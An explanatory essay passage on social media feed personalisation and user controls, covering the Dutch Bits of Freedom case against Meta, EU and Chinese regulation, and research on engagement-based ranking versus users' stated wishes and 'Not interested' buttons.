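On March 10, 2026, the Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, the penalties would reach that limit after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million. The court also rejected the group's complaint that the small "v" beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure, reasoning that people commonly recognise the symbol as a menu arrow.

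The victory was narrow because the appeal court did not need to decide whether Meta had broken the law. Meta had withdrawn its main objections shortly before the hearing. The first court's finding stands, but it is provisional. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* presents the appeal court as confirming that Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct" violated the Act, but the English translation of the judgment has the word "alleged" before "ongoing unlawful conduct". Meta told Reuters it was confident it complied with the Act and would challenge the ruling in "full scale" proceedings.

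Meta has also taken the fast-track case to the Dutch Supreme Court, Bits of Freedom announced in May 2026. The court will check whether the judges applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts. Fabbri writes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may return to the version of the feed used in the rest of the EU.

Bits of Freedom complained that people who choose the unprofiled feed get a different interface that lacks essential functions. The courts never ruled on this because the group hadn't attached a claim to the complaint. A platform can therefore obey the order to remember a user's choice and still make the unprofiled feed unpleasant to use. People who then return to the profiled feed may just want the missing functions, so their return doesn't show that they prefer to be profiled.

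### Enforcement elsewhere in Europe

Users in other EU countries depend mainly on regulators. Meta's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises it alongside the European Commission. On May 5, 2026, the regulator announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* that it would examine whether users can easily choose and change their feed, and whether the design manipulates them away from the unprofiled one. It can fine Meta up to 6 percent of turnover. Meta denies any breach and says it announced an unprofiled option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*. That doesn't answer the complaint that people can't easily find the option or keep it.

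The Irish investigations opened more than a year after the complaint, while the Dutch court first ruled about a month after the lawsuit began. Private lawsuits can be faster, but one that covers a single country lets a company run two versions of its app, as Meta now does. Meta argues that European regulators, not national courts, should handle the issue. Fabbri considers this legally unsound but agrees that it raises the question of why the Commission has not given official guidance on what makes a choice accessible.

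The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026 rests on the risk duties in articles 34 and 35, as Isola notes, so the outcome won't determine how long a platform must remember that a user has opted out of profiling. It could, however, change what TikTok's personalised feed recommends. TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

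It is also unknown how many people would opt out. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how often users switch to an unprofiled feed or give explicit feedback. Researchers could compare how many Dutch users chose the chronological feed before and after January 2026, using a neighbouring country as a control. The 4 percent who got the new version late would be a better control if Meta picked them at random, but Meta would have to share the data.

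### China's right to delete user tags

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendations took effect on March 1, 2022, before the European duties did. Article 17 requires providers to let users select or delete individual tags about their characteristics that are used for recommendations. Providers must also offer either an option that doesn't target a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop immediately.

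For the woman with the illness videos, the right to delete a tag looks more useful than anything in articles 27 and 38, because she could remove "oncology" and keep her cookery and language lessons. However, the rule doesn't say that a deleted tag must stay deleted, so a provider could infer it again from the next few videos, as Facebook did with Joanna's interests. The rule also suits systems that store interests as labels better than those that store them as embeddings, where deleting a tag may leave the underlying numbers unchanged.

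Chinese authorities have enforced the rules partly through campaigns. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and three other agencies ran a campaign on common problems with algorithms. They told platforms not to force users to select interest tags, to make recommendations more varied, and to set up "not interested" functions properly. Platforms inspected themselves first, and local authorities then checked the results. The regulator still had to mention "not interested" functions two and a half years after the rules took effect, which suggests that the right to delete tags hadn't made them unnecessary.

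The Douyin and Xiaohongshu users Li and colleagues interviewed still steered their feeds by skipping some posts and deliberately clicking on others. They may not have known about the tags on the settings page, or may have found swiping quicker.

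## Why companies rely on behaviour more than on stated wishes

Platforms have far more evidence of what people watch than of what they say they want. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* on a one-day workshop where people from seven large platforms discussed the subject with academics. On most of these platforms, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. A Facebook analysis from 2022 counted about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. A company that ranked videos only by stated wishes would have no information about what most of its users want.

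The companies cause some of this scarcity. One platform at the workshop had increased the use of its controls by as much as ten times by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them. Defaults also affect use. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the feature on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Inertia lowers the first figure and raises the second, so neither measures how many people wanted the feature.

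The scarcity of objections also doesn't explain why users who object to a topic keep seeing it. A company can give a rare signal a large weight, as X does, or train a model on it. Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post to train a model that predicts which posts people will dislike. When it added those predictions to its ranking, its survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8 to 10 percent less common.

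### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

The shortage of stated wishes mattered less when feeds mostly showed posts from accounts that users had followed, because following an account is a stated wish that lasts until the user withdraws it. In Meta's October 2025 call with investors, transcribed by MarketBeat (2025), Mark Zuckerberg described a first era of social media in which everything came from friends, family and followed accounts. By July 2026, Meta (2026) was describing a second large stock of content, from creators whom users don't follow. The platform has to choose from that stock without instructions from users.

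An antitrust case produced the best public figures on how far Facebook and Instagram have moved away from showing friends' posts. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in November 2025 that the two apps no longer formed a separate market from apps like TikTok. Friends' posts used to be the main reason to open either app, but Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, according to SpaceDaily. The rest of that time wasn't all spent on recommendations, since people also follow groups, pages and celebrities.

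YouTube and X made similar changes, and TikTok started out this way. Competition probably helped the model spread. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes the ruling as finding that the four largest apps now have "nearly identical main features" and that people move between them easily. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, Facebook gained the largest share of the freed time, followed by Instagram and YouTube. A company that showed only posts from followed accounts while its rivals recommended videos would risk losing its users' time to them. Meta told investors that better recommendations had led to 5 percent more time on Facebook and 10 percent more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. This is Meta's own attribution, and its investors wanted to hear that its spending on AI was paying off.

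Boasberg took the viewing figures as evidence of what people want. "Whatever users might say they desire", he wrote, they seem to come for "unconnected videos picked just for them". Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* points out that the published ruling redacts nearly all the details of the supporting experiments, and suggests that Meta probably measured use rather than asking people's opinions. If so, Boasberg assumed that people want what they watch, which a user disputes when she presses "Not interested". The court didn't need to resolve that question to decide whether Meta had a monopoly.

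### Does unwanted content earn money?

Meta gets over 97 percent of its revenue from advertising, and a user who stays longer sees more ads. If the woman who researched her relative's illness keeps watching videos she would rather not see, Meta earns money from her viewing. A button that removed those videos completely could therefore reduce Meta's revenue.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, tested a related idea. Jesse McCrosky, one of its four authors, also co-wrote Mozilla's study of YouTube's buttons. In July 2022 the team recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a desktop browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants without telling them. It used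 a low threshold, hiding any text that its software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. Over six weeks it hid about 7 percent of what the platforms served, which reduced the average toxicity of what these participants saw by 73 percent.

People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2 percent, and Facebook served them 27 percent fewer ads. The team counted ads hidden by the extension as seen, so the hiding can't have caused the drop in ads. Time on YouTube fell by 6.8 percent. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly, and ads there fell by about 6 percent, a weakly significant change. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so some of the time Facebook lost went to its competitors.

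Some people in the experiment may have liked the toxic posts, though. Nobody had asked for anything to disappear, and the people who had seen the most toxic content beforehand cut back the most when it was gone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The team also asked how much money people would need to read more posts of the same kind. There was some evidence that people wanted more money for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but not for posts that merely contained swearing. So some content probably attracts clicks from people who would pay a little to avoid it. The experiments don't show that any company has weakened a button for this reason.

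#### Fewer ads, or worse ones

Three of the same economists then studied the ads themselves. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users for *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* and recorded their activity for six weeks. The extension then hid most ads for one group and replaced many of another group's ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group.

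Hiding ads reduced their share of what people saw by 82 percent, but time on Facebook rose by only about 6 percent, an increase that wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. Facebook would therefore gain little extra use by showing fewer ads, so if it removed the clinic's ads from the woman's feed, it would want to fill the space with something else. In the invented auction between the clinic and the cookware shop, the clinic's ad was worth 8 cents each time it appeared (a $20 bid times a 0.4 percent chance of a booking), and the shop's ad was worth 5 cents. At those bids, Facebook would lose 3 cents each time it respected her wish and showed the shop's ad instead.

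The mismatched ads got far fewer clicks. They had no significant effect on time spent during the first six weeks, but over the full nineteen-week intervention people spent 13 percent less time on Facebook. These results give the company a good commercial reason to keep profiling its users, and may mean that users benefit from relevant ads too. Similarly, the court in the antitrust case found that the quality of Meta's ads had improved, partly because they were more relevant to users' interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*.

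But ads meant for strangers ignore both a person's wishes and her behaviour. The woman who rejects ads for clinics and keeps the ones for cookware makes her profile more accurate. The experiment is evidence of what is lost when targeting is switched off, but it provides little evidence of what is lost when users can correct it. Neither change affected how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, although the estimates were imprecise.

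#### Giving up the ranking altogether

Companies have also tested feeds that rely mainly on whom people follow. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election in which consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first. Over three months, they spent substantially less time on both platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the decline at 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. They also report that a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

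These large losses explain why no big platform has gone back to chronological order by default, but platforms would lose less by listening to users. Participants in the 2020 experiment didn't choose the chronological feed, and it showed them more political and untrustworthy content, which few people would ask for. Abandoning the ranking is also a much bigger change than respecting one objection within it.

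Other changes to the ranking have reduced the time people spend on platforms much less. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension around the 2024 US election. For six months, the extension either left their feeds alone or altered them in one of five ways, such as moving constructive posts up or adding news from reliable sources. Across the five versions, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. None of the versions used what the participants said they wanted. Google's engineers ran the closest test of that when they trained a model on dislikes, and it hardly reduced the number of viewers.

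Stronger controls may threaten revenue even less than that, because so few people use them. Social Media Today argued that Instagram's topic list could reduce viewing by letting people choose their own topics, since recommended Reels drive the app's growth, but that most people won't bother. If so, Instagram would lose very little revenue by making the control work perfectly, but could lose more by making it prominent. Protecting revenue is therefore a better explanation for controls that are hard to find than for controls that don't work.

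### When watching more leaves people worse off

A company could make the same mistakes even if it didn't put revenue first. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl out of kindness, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their mathematical model describes a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

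The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each video, there is a probability q that her reflective self still wants another. While it does, each video is worth v to her on average, and watching it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. But there is also a probability p that a video hooks her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one whether she wants to or not. If she visits at all, the average number of videos she watches is

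T = 1 / (1 - q) + p / (1 - p)

and her average net benefit from the visit is

S = (v - W) / (1 - q) - pW / (1 - p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos she wants, and the second covers the videos she watches afterwards only because she is hooked. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, so she stays away if S would be negative.

If v is 2 and W is 1, each video she wants leaves her better off by 1 and each unwanted one leaves her worse off by 1.

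| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that interest her for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 4/5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop watching | 4/5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes from the first feed increase her viewing from five videos to nine. One nearly doubles the value she gets from the visit and the other removes most of it, but the platform records nine videos either way. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, her viewing keeps rising and the company's figures look excellent for a long time. She then quits abruptly when the visit is no longer worth her time.

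In this model, making a video more gripping can benefit the user if it also makes the video more valuable. With v = 2 + 0.8p, for example, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Viewing rises throughout, so the company can't tell from viewing alone when her benefit starts to fall.

The woman who watches treatment videos at night out of dread fits the table's third row. Her "Not interested" can be read as a statement of what she wants on reflection, which is the information the platform in the model lacks. A company that gave such statements little weight would be discarding some of its best evidence about whether longer viewing is good or bad for her.

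The model proves that maximising viewing can harm people, but it can't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. That seems reasonable for a man trying to give up gambling, but less so for someone who feels vaguely guilty about enjoying celebrity gossip.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between engagement and stated wishes on Twitter. They recruited 806 users in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. An extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether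 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets from the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The political tweets from the ranking were also angrier and more hostile to the other side.

The gap is smaller than critics of engagement ranking might expect. Overall, users rated the ranking no worse than the follow list, but hardly any better. In Twitter's internal tests, the ranking had increased the time people spent on the platform. Most of that extra time evidently didn't come from tweets that people said they much preferred. The study didn't cover health content, so it doesn't show whether illness videos resemble political tweets in this respect.

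Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility, almost entirely because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A company could reasonably hesitate to give people exactly what they ask for if this is the result. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

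### The companies' case

Users' statements can be unreliable as well as rare. People at the workshop found that answers change with the wording of a question, and that they rarely get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Some users also report or block posts tactically, so that the platform will show them to fewer people. One platform trained a model to predict how users would answer survey questions about a post. Its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

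That is a good argument against relying on guesses about what people would say, but a much weaker one against acting on an objection a user has actually made. When the woman rejects a video about chemotherapy, the company knows she objects, though it may be unsure how far her objection extends.

Tastes also change, so an instruction from last year may be out of date, but an expiry date or a reminder would deal with that.

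Companies do not rely on behaviour alone. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. They ask a small random sample of users, for example, whether a post was worth their time, and predict everyone else's answers. Meta said in July 2026 that it was adding large language models to its recommendation systems to better understand people's interests and "what their goals are" when they use its apps. Such a model might recognise that someone is watching treatment videos because a relative is sick, and not as a hobby. It would still be inferring the viewer's goals, and the viewer would still need a way to correct it.

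#### Would better control keep people longer?

The companies' most interesting argument is that they want users to come back next year, so they have no reason to annoy them today. Some experiments support this. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, watch time fell 0.5 percent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users by removing some quality measures from their ranking. These users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but less active after two years.

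In both cases the company decided what counted as poor quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite no comparable experiment on user controls. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting answers to surveys about individual posts was linked to long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Some of the paper's authors worked for platforms, and much of what the workshop heard remains private. Better user controls could plausibly keep people on a platform longer, but no published experiment has tested this.

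The delays in these results matter because companies usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. At that stage, YouTube's change would have looked like a small loss, and the mismatched ads on Facebook would have looked harmless. If a stronger "Not interested" button also reduced viewing at first and brought benefits after three months, a two-week test would show only the drop. Many platforms keep comparison groups for six to twelve months, long enough to notice such a benefit, but only for features they have already launched. A company could therefore end up with weak controls even if nobody intended that.

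### Has control declined?

These explanations address why control might be weak, but not whether it used to be stronger. The main tests of the past twelve years measured the following reductions in unwanted content.

| Year of test | Control | Reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Removing a dating interest from Google's ad settings | 67% | Automated browsers that kept the interest |
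| 2022 | YouTube's "Not interested", pressed by volunteers | 11% | Volunteers whose button did nothing |
| 2022 | YouTube's "Not interested", pressed by automated accounts | 88% | The same accounts before pressing it |
| 2024 | Facebook's "See less", for parenting ads | 38%, not significant | People who took no action |
| 2025 (published in 2026) | TikTok's "Not interested", for cooking videos | 84% | Accounts that kept watching |

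Somebody could use this table to show a decline, by picking 67, 11 and 38 percent, or an improvement, by picking 67, 88 and 84 percent. The two tests from 2022 differ by 77 percentage points even though they concern the same button on the same platform. Differences in method can therefore produce a larger gap than any between the years.

Comparing only similar tests reveals little about whether the controls have changed over time. The automated accounts on YouTube in 2022 and on TikTok in 2025 got almost the same result, but TikTok's button could have become much better or much worse in the meantime without affecting YouTube's figure. The two advertising tests produced figures of 67 and then 38 percent, but the first used new browsers with about an hour of history, and the second used real people, some of whom the researchers had sent to advertisers' websites. Facebook's control might have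 scored just as badly in 2014 if it had existed then.

Users have less say than before in one respect, because the accounts they choose to follow supply a smaller part of what they see. If the woman unfollowed every friend on Facebook, she would affect only content that takes up about 17 percent of the average American's time there. A decade ago, according to Boasberg's description, people opened the app to see friends' updates, so unfollowing them all would have emptied most of her feed.

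A follow list never let a user reject a subject, and she can now choose from topic lists, keyword filters and written instructions. Whether these tools make up for the follow list's lost influence depends on how well they work, and nobody outside the companies has measured that for most of them. Boasberg found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. He may be right, but people can prefer an app that gives them less control.

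Companies could find out whether their buttons have become weaker by keeping a small random group of users whose presses of "Not interested" have no effect, much as Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years. Comparing that group with everyone else each year would reveal the trend that outside audits can't provide. Outsiders have a more limited option on X. If the company keeps publishing a trained model with its code, researchers could measure how much one objection changes the predictions in each new version. Those measurements would begin in 2026, too late to test a claim about the past.
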